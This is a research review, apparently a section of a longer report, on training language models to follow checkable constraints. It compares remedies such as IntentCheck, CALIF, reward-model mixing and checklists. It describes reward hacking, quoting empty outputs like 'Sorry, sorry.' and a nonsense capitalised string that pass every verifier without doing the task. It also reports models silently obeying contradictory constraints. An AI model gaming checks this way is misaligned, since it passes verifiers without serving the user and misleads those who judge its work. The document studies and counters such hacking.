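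In reinforcement learning, the reward adds to the problem. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025), for example, scores each hard constraint as pass or fail, which gives no credit for a sensible departure. Suppose the landlord's conflicting instruction and the demand for two uses of "sorry" both get past the filter. A 30-word notice that says "sorry" twice and doesn't mention the conflict meets two of the three constraints, while a short question about the length meets only the word limit. If the reward is the share of constraints met, the notice scores 0.67 and the question 0.33. With an all-or-nothing reward, both score 0, so the model learns nothing from either.

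Verifiers count honest objections as failures. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), one constraint is to write without a given letter. GPT-5.2 failed it 493 times, but 443 of those failures were objections that the task was infeasible, and those objections contained the forbidden letter. The check scored them the same as texts that simply broke the rule, whether or not the objections were correct. Only three of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 628 failures were objections. Both models had already been released, so the figures don't show how constraint training affected either of them.

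The argument about rewards doesn't carry over directly to supervised tuning, because a response in the training data can ask a question, or depart from the instructions and explain clearly why. But filters may remove these responses too. For example, Auto Evol-Instruct's rule against responses that contain "Thank you" and end with a question mark could easily exclude a polite request for clarification.

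### The reply

The calculation about text messages also supports the opposite view. If constraints are evidence of what users want, a model that satisfies them will usually serve the user's purpose, even if it never infers that purpose. Typing a constraint takes effort, so people who state one usually mean it. They may also have information that the model lacks, such as the size of a box on a form or advice from a lawyer.

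A model that overrides constraints is also unreliable. If another program has to read its output, even a sensible-looking departure from the required format can break the whole process. Many departures have nothing to do with judgement. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models complied more than 99% of the time when a constraint matched their usual way of writing code, but compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower when a constraint went against their habits. A reward that excused departures in general would also excuse those caused by habit.

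This reply works well for most instructions, but it barely addresses the three tests, in which obeying the stated constraints isn't enough. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model that becomes more obedient can still recognise the occasional constraint that makes no sense.

### Models notice conflicts but seldom mention them

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, tested how finished models handle conflicting constraints. They wrote 100 requests for things such as emails and travel plans, and had GPT-4o add six types of constraint to each. GPT-4o also wrote further constraints that contradicted the first ones. For example, one email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human annotators corrected what GPT-4o wrote.

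The researchers first asked the models directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on F1, which combines precision and recall. Always answering "yes" would score about 67%, since roughly half of the instructions in each test contained a conflict. Many of the smaller models scored lower than that.

When the same kind of instruction came as an ordinary request, the models rarely mentioned the conflict. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o simply wrote a response in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification in 36% and resolved the conflict openly in another 9%. The models were also more likely to obey the later constraint. This could be a sensible rule if people correct themselves as they write, but the rule doesn't depend on what the text is for.

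These models detected more conflicts than they mentioned, which suggests that they understood more than their behaviour showed. Prompting them to check for conflicts and ask about them changed that behaviour a great deal. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 96% of instructions with one conflict, up from 1%, but it also asked on 40% of instructions with no conflict, so it was still not good at judging when to ask.

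This pattern fits the argument that constraint training discourages models from objecting. It also fits the simpler explanation that most post-training rewards models for giving an answer. He and colleagues had no versions of the models from before constraint training, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

### Constraints that a good answer already meets

Much of the team behind the Crab dataset studied the effect of adding constraints that a model's answer already meets. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and derived five constraints from its correct answer, such as its length, keywords and method. They added these to the problem and measured how often the model still solved it. A model that reads instructions for their purpose should do just as well as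 before, because its original answer is still right.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved an average of 91.4% of the tasks it had previously got right across mathematics, programming, and questions that combine several facts. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.9% on IFEval but solved only 50.8% of the programming tasks it had previously got right. A separate experiment varied the number of required keywords from 1 to 16. Models included more than 94% of the keywords on average but solved only 84% of the mathematics problems.

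The constraints cause only part of the drop. As a control, the researchers reworded some mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions without adding constraints. Six models kept about 95% of their successes on the reworded problems and 89% on the constrained ones. About half of the loss therefore came from the rewording alone, probably because some of the original successes were lucky. The control covers only mathematics, where the losses were smallest.

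Qi and colleagues also found that models paid more attention to the constraints when they failed than when they succeeded, and suggested that this interferes with their reasoning. It is unclear which causes which, since a model might also pay more attention to the constraints after its reasoning has gone wrong. Some failures were mistakes in reasoning, and others were correct solutions with a missing unit or an incomplete program. Neither means that the model misunderstood the goal, since someone who sets a mathematics problem almost certainly wants the right answer.

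The team compared types of post-training within the Qwen2.5 family. Models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics tended to handle the added constraints better than models tuned on long chains of reasoning. But none of these types trained models on constraints, so the comparison doesn't show whether IF-RLVR reduces or worsens the interference. *SciMIF* (2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy in most scientific fields when GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 have to meet added constraints, but it also tested only finished models.

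### Before and after instruction tuning

The closest thing to a before-and-after test is about instruction tuning in general. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis, with and without a trivial constraint such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". GPT-4o then compared each model's two responses to a request side by side and scored how thoroughly they covered the topic. The table shows how much the constraint changed the scores on average.

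| Model | Pretrained version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +7% | −48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | −26% |
| Mistral 7B | −11% | −17% |

A ban on commas doesn't imply that the user wants less information, but the tuned models included less anyway. They could write fuller answers under the same constraint. When Llama wrote an unconstrained response first and then rewrote it to meet the constraint, the result was 96% as long as the original, compared with 49% when it had to answer and meet the constraint at once. The researchers describe the shortening as a failure of planning.

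The pretrained models' scores had less room to fall, because even their unconstrained answers scored only about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned models. The pretrained models may also have ignored some of the bans, which wouldn't lower their scores. A shorter answer doesn't always mean the model misread the request. Telling Qwen to leave out opening phrases such as "Certainly!" cut its responses from 448 words to 113, but someone who gives that instruction may well want a brief reply.

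The researchers suggest training on varied constraints so that a model's ability to answer no longer depends on a few familiar patterns of wording, but they didn't test this remedy. If they are right, constraint data could help a model keep to the user's purpose, contrary to the argument for harm.

### Requirements the user leaves out

In early 2026, a question about a car wash became a popular test of unstated requirements. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), it began when a social media user told four assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four said he should walk, although he needed to bring the car to wash it.

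*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines the mistake by comparing the probabilities that models give to "walk" and "drive". Six of seven models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six versions of the question. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards "drive", while changing the stated goal had smaller and less consistent effects. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) also argues that the stated distance leads models to overlook the unstated need to bring the car.

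Additional instructions can make this worse. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts when a short prompt set out steps for reasoning. When the same steps were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in real products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The trial was small and used a single question, but it suggests that too many stated instructions can make a model miss an obvious need, whatever its training.

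Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 finished models on a wider range of tasks in a simulated iPhone. In one task, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. Connecting the AirPods satisfies the stated request, but the agent also has to combine the two stereo channels and correct a balance setting that favours one ear, or they won't hear the same thing.

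The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. The researchers, who work for the data company Labelbox, kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so this score doesn't measure how often the model misunderstands ordinary requests. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions. Many failures came from not checking the relevant settings, which might reflect carelessness more than a poor understanding of people.

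Models are better at meeting unstated requirements when those requirements are common. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that three models almost perfectly satisfied 41.1% of unstated requirements. The share was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for those that applied under certain conditions. Asking users questions doesn't reliably reveal what they left unstated. In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), models interviewed simulated users about their needs, and almost all uncovered fewer than 1% of the unstated style preferences. Both studies tested finished models.

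### Hidden constraints are not hidden purposes

*ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does train models on constraints that an instruction leaves implicit. The model has to work out a constraint through knowledge, arithmetic and logic. For the tenant notice, such an instruction might be: "If December has an odd number of days, end with an apology." The model has to recall that December has 31 days, recognise that 31 is odd and add the apology. The researchers represent such steps as a graph, which lets a program check the result.

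Among the Qwen3 models tested, the 32-billion-parameter one fully satisfied 21.4% of the instructions in the researchers' own test before this training and 57.6% after supervised tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Its FollowBench score rose from 71.6% to 79.0%. Supervised tuning alone raised that score to 78.7%, while reinforcement learning alone left it at 71.7%.

This study compares models before and after constraint training, but it doesn't measure how well they infer purpose. The text of the instruction and some general knowledge determine the correct answer, so the model never has to consider why the landlord wants an apology. The pipeline also filters out contradictory instructions. When constraints build up over a conversation, newer ones take priority, so the model can resolve many conflicts by checking which constraint came last.

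### The experiment that would settle it

A limited search found no controlled test of how well a model infers the purpose of a request before and after constraint training. Such a test would train several copies of one model on the same requests, some with constraints drawn at random from a list and others with checkable constraints that real users had attached to those requests. Researchers would train each kind with both supervised tuning and IF-RLVR, and add a supervised copy that saw no constraints. Comparing random with real constraints would show whether it does any harm to train on constraints that have no reason behind them.

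The test instructions should come in pairs that use the same constraint. "Don't mention any day or date" defeats the point of a notice about Tuesday's water supply, but it suits a permanent sign about how to report a leak. The people who write the instructions would record their purpose in advance, without showing it to the model. A useful measure is then

D = P(departs or asks | constraint defeats the purpose) − P(departs or asks | constraint serves it)

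Suppose a model departs from the constraint or asks about it in 50% of the first kind of case and 20% of the second, so that D is 0.30. If training changes these figures to 35% and 5%, D is still 0.30. The model follows the constraint without question more often, but still distinguishes between the two kinds of case as well as it did before. If the figures change to 22% and 20%, D falls to 0.02, and the model's behaviour hardly depends on whether the constraint makes sense. Similar pairs, with and without a conflict or an unstated need, would cover the other two tests.

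Human judges should compare the responses side by side. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had an LLM judge score Llama's responses one at a time, quality seemed to fall by only 3.5%, but direct comparison showed a 23.4% loss of thoroughness. The researchers should also ask each model directly what the user is trying to achieve. If its answers stay correct while D falls, the training has changed the model's priorities but not its understanding.

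## Can a model be trained to satisfy both the constraint and the request?

Several teams have trained models to satisfy constraints with much less damage to their answers. Most add a reward for answering the request, which constraint verifiers don't measure. This reward can come from a reward model, an LLM judge, or a calculation of how likely the response would be if the model were given only the request. Each method reduces the gain in constraint satisfaction.

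### Adding a preference score

Pyatkin and colleagues combined their verifiers with a general reward model. If V is the verifier reward and S is the reward model's score, the final reward F is

F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V, if V ≤ 0

They set the threshold at 7 because this was close to the reward model's average score. A response with a verifier reward of 1 receives 2 if the reward model scores it above the threshold, and 0.5 otherwise. Presumably, the landlord's careful 25-word notice would receive 2 and "Sorry, sorry." would receive 0.5. With an all-or-nothing verifier, the useful 18-word notice with only one apology narrowly fails and would still receive 0, so it would score lower than the empty apology.

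A score far above 7 earns no more reward than a score just above 7. This limits how much a model can gain by exploiting quirks of the reward model, which measures quality imperfectly.

The table compares this mixture with training on verifiers alone. Both models started from the same Tülu 3 DPO model.

| Benchmark | Before | Verifiers only | Verifiers and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
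| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The mixture prevented most of the damage on AlpacaEval, but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Some of the difference may come from less training, which would probably have reduced both the gain and the loss. The mixture run lasted 1,100 steps and drew 8 responses per prompt, while the standard set-up drew 16 and took about a day for 2,000 steps.

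The AlpacaEval score of 31.6 shows that the model still answers ordinary requests well, but it is weaker evidence that the model properly answers constrained requests.

### Requiring a judge's approval

Guo and colleagues criticise the preference mixture for trading constraint-following against general performance instead of removing the cause of the hacking. Their own method, IntentCheck, has an LLM judge work out what the instruction is meant to achieve and decide whether the response achieves it. The reward for a response y to an instruction I is

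R(I, y) = T(I, y) ∧ H(I, y)

where T is the judge's verdict on the intent, H is 1 if the response meets every constraint, and ∧ means "and". The reward is 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. "Sorry, sorry." would receive 0, because it passes the verifiers but doesn't inform the tenants.

The judge's prompt covers the aims of the instruction, the logic of the response, its suitability for the type of task, and safety. Failure on any of these is enough for rejection. The instruction's label in the prompt suggests that the judge sees the instruction without its hard constraints.

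One example from a run without IntentCheck shows what the judge has to catch. The request was to classify a restaurant review as negative or positive and briefly explain the choice. The constraints required capital letters, at least two passages in italics and fewer than three uses of the letter "y". The model wrote "IT IS \*ITALIC TEXT\* OF \*TEXT\* IS SO \*TEXT\* OF THE DAY". This meets all three constraints but doesn't classify the review.

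Guo and colleagues credit IntentCheck with reducing the hack rate on their trap instructions from 14.53% to 7.60%, but they don't state which two configurations these figures compare. The higher figure can't be the peak for training with scripts alone, which was 65.74%. It might be the rate of the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the baseline in the same experiment, which would mean the model cheated less after training than before. It might also come from a run that used the judge for soft constraints but not for intent. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how much IntentCheck helps.

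Hack rates were high in training runs without IntentCheck. They were much lower with a 7-billion-parameter judge and slightly lower still with a 32-billion-parameter one. The judge's size affected the model's other abilities more than it affected hack rates.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | Average of 12 general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.64 | 66.95 |
| Trained with the 7B judge | 81.89 | 64.70 |
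| Trained with the 32B judge | 83.73 | 67.18 |

The same judge also checked the soft constraints, so the smaller judge may have lowered performance through those checks instead of through IntentCheck. Using a judge of the same size as the model being trained isn't necessarily harmful. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved by about eight points on IFEval when the judge was also Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, while its general average stayed almost the same.

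Judging every response takes a lot of hardware. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took eight GPUs, and running the judge took another eight. The training ran for 600 steps over about 35 hours. With five responses to each of 64 instructions per step, the judge would have to give about 192,000 verdicts on intent.

### Comparing a response with the model's usual answer

Yoon and colleagues wanted a judge-free reward for answering the request. Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), uses ℓ, the average log-likelihood per token that the reference policy assigns to a response given only the request. The verifier reward does not include ℓ.

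Before training, the reference policy writes two responses for each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. It then scores both given only the request. The score of the constrained response is ℓ₀ and the score of the unconstrained one is ℓ₁. Usually ℓ₀ is lower, since a constraint tends to push the text away from the model's usual answer. If r is the share of constraints that a new response meets, its reward is

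- r, if ℓ < ℓ₀
- r + α, if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and r > 0
- 0, if ℓ > ℓ₁

In the main experiments α was 0.1. A response between the two values that meets no constraint receives 0.

For the landlord's notice, suppose ℓ₀ is −1.7 and ℓ₁ is −1.2. The likelihoods are invented. All three responses in the table meet both constraints.

| Response | ℓ | Position | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, sorry." | −6.0 | Below ℓ₀ | 1.0 |
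| Careful notice, 25 words | −1.5 | Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | 1.1 |
| "The water will be off on Tuesday. Sorry." written three times | −0.6 | Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

A response below ℓ₀ fits the request less well than what the model would have written under the same constraints before training, so it keeps its credit for the constraints but gets no bonus. A response between the two values is at least as likely as that earlier answer, so it gets the bonus.

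A response above ℓ₁ is more predictable than the model's answer without constraints. Yoon and colleagues see no reason why adapting to a constraint should require this, so they treat it as a sign of cheating. This rule could also penalise a good response that uses plain, predictable wording. If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, no response can earn the bonus. A response then earns r up to ℓ₁ and nothing above it.

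### Why likelihood can't be the reward by itself

A simpler approach would be to pay more for every increase in likelihood. Yoon and colleagues tested this with the reward

r + α · exp(ℓ), if r > 0

This encourages repetition because a language model assigns higher probability to text that already appears in its context. Suppose a ten-token sentence has an average log-likelihood of −1.5, or −15 in total. Each token in a repeat of that sentence might score −0.1. Four copies then total −15 − 3 = −18 over 40 tokens, which raises the average to −0.45 even though the repeats add no information.

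The model learned to do this. The average log-likelihood of Qwen3-1.7B's responses rose from −1.50 to −0.68, and the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71.3% to 17.7%. These were the long, repetitive responses whose quality had dropped to 1.91.

Removing either limit from CALIF also caused problems. The table shows what happened to Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Length in tokens |
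|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifiers only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |

Without the lower limit, "Sorry, sorry." would receive the same bonus as the careful notice, and the model behaved much as it did with verifiers alone. Without the upper limit, responses became longer and somewhat worse.

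CALIF doesn't seem to depend much on which two reference responses it draws. When Yoon and colleagues estimated the limits from eight responses of each kind, using either a narrower or a wider region, quality stayed between 4.00 and 4.04.

### How a bonus of 0.1 can be enough

CALIF gives "Sorry, sorry." nearly as much reward as the careful notice, but it still works because GRPO uses each response's reward relative to the others in its group. The table shows an example group made up of the careful notice, "Sorry, sorry." and two 60-word notices with no apology. A full pass earns a verifier reward of 1, and the resulting advantages are in brackets.

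| Reward | Careful notice | "Sorry, sorry." | Each long notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers only | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Verifiers and reward model | 2 (+1.68) | 0.5 (−0.15) | 0 (−0.76) |
| IntentCheck | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| CALIF | 1.1 (+1.09) | 1 (+0.90) | 0 (−1.00) |

In this group, CALIF still makes the empty apology more likely, the reward model makes it slightly less likely, and IntentCheck scores it as a failure. The result for the reward model depends on how the verifiers award points. If each constraint were worth one point, "Sorry, sorry." would receive 1.5, above the group's average of 1.125, and training would reinforce it.

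When every response in a group passes, verifiers alone give no training signal. If the group contains three careful notices and one "Sorry, sorry.", CALIF gives rewards of 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the small standard deviation gives each notice an advantage of +0.58 and the apology −1.73. Training with CALIF on prompts the model already passes therefore teaches it to prefer the proper answer.

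This probably explains why the size of the bonus mattered so little. Yoon and colleagues tried values of α from 0.001 to 1, and all raised constraint satisfaction without lowering quality.

### What CALIF achieved

The next table gives averages for the same five model configurations on which verifier-only training had caused response quality to collapse.

| Measure | Before | Verifiers only | CALIF |
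|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, constraint satisfaction | 26.98 | 44.93 | 34.64 |
| IFBench, response quality | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| AdvancedIF, all criteria met | 28.3 | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 62.0 | 59.7 | 65.0 |
| ComplexBench, meaning | 61.1 | 57.2 | 63.9 |
| ComplexBench, usefulness | 57.7 | 51.4 | 57.6 |

CALIF kept about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction and lost none of the quality. On prompts that a model passed both before and after training, quality changed by an average of +0.01 points, whereas verifier-only training had lowered it by 1.26. On prompts that went from failing to passing, quality fell by 0.28 points instead of 2.05.

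Individual responses also improved. On the prompt that had produced "config", the CALIF model explained what the Python function does and scored 7. It also defined all four musical forms using the required "!?!?" markers.

Across the three benchmarks with broader criteria, CALIF scored above the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while verifier-only training did so in 14. Three of CALIF's five exceptions were on ComplexBench's measure of usefulness, where the average barely changed. CALIF seems to have made the models better at following instructions and left their answers about as useful as before.

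### Likelihood or a judge?

Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with two judges, the starting model and the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used the same verifiers and the same bonus of 0.1, but gave the bonus when a judge scored the response above that judge's average.

| Model and reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B, own judge | 28.11 | 4.64 |
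| Tülu 3 8B, larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, own judge | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, larger judge | 41.00 | 5.32 |

Training with the larger judge gave both models their best quality ratings, but they satisfied more constraints when trained with CALIF. The judges had an advantage on quality because they scored training responses with the same prompt later used for evaluation. Including the broader benchmarks, CALIF beat both judges on 10 of the 11 measures for Tülu 3 and on 7 for Qwen3.

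The experiment used judges with a small bonus rather than IntentCheck's veto, so it doesn't show how CALIF would compare with IntentCheck. The percentages in this table can't be used to rank the three remedies either, because the published results come from different models and benchmarks.

| | Gain in satisfaction, compared with no safeguard | Extra computation | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | IFBench: +4.5 instead of +19.1 | A score from an 8-billion-parameter model for each response that passes | Learned reward model |
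| IntentCheck | IFEval: +11.1 instead of +17.4 | Eight processors for the judge, besides eight for training | LLM, which works better if it is large |
| CALIF | IFBench: +7.7 instead of +17.9 | Two reference responses per prompt, then at most one extra pass per response | None |

CALIF adds little overhead because the reference policy is usually already in memory for the KL penalty. Scoring a finished response takes a single pass through the model, while a judge model has to generate its verdict as text.

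The first column overstates the loss from all three remedies, because some of the constraint satisfaction gained from verifiers alone comes from responses like "config", and users lose nothing when a model stops producing those.

### Can a stronger KL penalty do the same job?

Guo and colleagues found high hack rates in runs that used a KL penalty without IntentCheck. This casts some doubt on the easiest remedy, which would be to increase the KL penalty that most of these training programmes already include.

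Yoon and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty restores response quality but leaves almost no improvement in constraint satisfaction. They raised the penalty's strength, β, for Qwen3-1.7B in steps from 0 to 0.05. At 0.05, response quality returned to its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction was 23.00%, compared with 22.22% before training. CALIF reached 28.78% at almost the same quality, a gain about eight times as large.

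The two findings are compatible if the penalties differed in strength. Guo and colleagues give a coefficient of 0.005 for the penalty when they tested it in the full method. If they used the same value in the runs without IntentCheck, it was a tenth of the value that restored quality for Yoon and colleagues. Both teams used GRPO, which rescales the rewards in each group, so the coefficients should be roughly comparable despite the different models and data.

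In theory, even a weak penalty should protect the careful notice. The policy π\* that maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π\*(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x, c) · exp(r(y) / β)

where π_ref is the reference policy and ∝ means "is proportional to". The careful notice and "Sorry, sorry." have the same verifier reward r, so training should multiply their probabilities by the same factor. The notice would then remain as much more likely than the apology as it was before.

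A small model may not be able to learn the ideal policy, which satisfies both the constraint and the request. A weak penalty for moving away from the reference policy lets the model meet the constraint by writing less. A strong penalty prevents this but also makes it harder for the model to learn to count words, since that also requires moving away from the reference policy.

CALIF compares the response with the request alone and doesn't penalise movement within the permitted region. It also worked when Yoon and colleagues removed the KL penalty.

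### Checklists and rubrics

Another option is to have the verifiers check the request too. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) extract a checklist from each instruction. LLM judges and verifier programs score the response on each item, and the combined scores provide the reward.

A checklist for the landlord might have four items: the notice says the water will be off, mentions Tuesday, has under 40 words, and uses "sorry" at least twice. If all items count equally, the careful notice scores 1 and "Sorry, sorry." scores 0.5. The 18-word notice with one apology scores 0.75, so it now ranks above "Sorry, sorry."

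This was the only training method Viswanathan and colleagues compared that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five of their benchmarks. The share of FollowBench instructions for which the model met every constraint rose by 4 points. Its score on InFoBench, which checks an instruction's requirements one by one, rose by 6 points, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, rose by 3. The Arena-Hard gain is encouraging because training on verifiers alone had lowered the Tülu 3 model's score on a similar test by 12 points.

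*AdvancedIF* (2025) applies the same idea with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. Its method, RIFL, fine-tunes a separate model to check responses against the rubrics. A Llama 4 Maverick model trained with RIFL scored 58.1% on the paper's benchmark, also called AdvancedIF, and 90.0% on IFEval. The AdvancedIF benchmark uses rubrics too, so that score partly measures what the training rewarded.

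A model can still hack a rubric-based reward by learning to satisfy the checker's wording, just as it can learn to satisfy a program, so the *AdvancedIF* experiments test whether changing the form of the reward reduces hacking. But a rubric that covers the required content at least removes the incentive to leave it out. Consistent with this, responses kept their length in Goldstein and colleagues' control, where the reward covered required content.

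### Changing the instructions

All these remedies change the reward, not the constraints. Developers could also avoid constraints that users wouldn't attach to the request. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) grouped tasks into 28 types and constraints into 26, then used real user data to find which types of constraint people add to which types of task. Their pipeline allows only combinations that fit this pattern. A language model expands the instructions, and people help remove constraints that are redundant, conflicting or inappropriate.

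The resulting dataset has 31,088 instructions in Chinese and English, with an average of 7.8 constraints. Training takes place in two stages:

1. **Soft constraints.** The model learns by preference optimisation from one good response and three worse ones. The worse ones come from instructions in which the pipeline has dropped half of the soft constraints, dropped all of them or reversed their meaning.
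2. **Hard constraints.** The model trains with GRPO, and its reward is the share of hard constraints that pass a program's check.

The gains in constraint satisfaction were as large as those from verifiers alone in other studies, and general conversation didn't suffer.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.4 | 24.4 | 7.4 |
| After both stages | 87.0 | 44.2 | 7.5 |
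| Tülu 3 8B, supervised model | 68.3 | 22.1 | 6.3 |
| After both stages | 90.4 | 50.3 | 7.1 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the second stage doesn't sacrifice quality to satisfy the programs. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because MT-Bench measures ordinary conversation and could miss empty answers to constrained prompts. The Tülu 3 model also had no earlier preference training, and such training had raised the same family's AlpacaEval score by about 21 points. The first stage might have raised the MT-Bench score enough to hide a loss in the second. Each result comes from a single run.

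The first stage doesn't teach the model to avoid empty answers either, because the worse responses still answer the request and differ from the better ones mainly in which soft constraints they follow. If the method protects quality, the more suitable constraints may be the reason, but the researchers didn't compare them with randomly drawn ones.

### Purpose, or just a fuller answer?

The reward model and the quality judges score how good a response seems overall. This discourages responses like "Sorry, sorry," but a long notice with plumbing advice might score well even if the landlord needed a text message.

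CALIF rewards similarity to what the starting model would have written. If that model's response would have served the landlord's purpose, CALIF helps to preserve this, but it would also preserve a mistake such as sending the email with every tenant's address visible. A question about the missing hours would be unlikely to earn the bonus if the starting model seldom produced such questions.

IntentCheck mainly checks whether the response carries out the request, so it is further from purposive reading than it sounds. Suppose again that the landlord's notice about Tuesday must not mention any day or date. A judge that doesn't see the ban should reject any response that omits Tuesday, while the verifier rejects any that includes it. Every response then scores 0, whether it ignores the ban or sensibly asks what the ban is for, so the model learns nothing about how to handle the conflict.

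A rubric could reward responses that serve the purpose of a request if the person writing it knows what that purpose is. For the text message, it might include "can be sent as a single text" and "asks for the hours or leaves a space for them". For the ban on dates, it could give full marks for pointing out the problem. A checklist extracted from the landlord's words alone would not reliably include any of these items.
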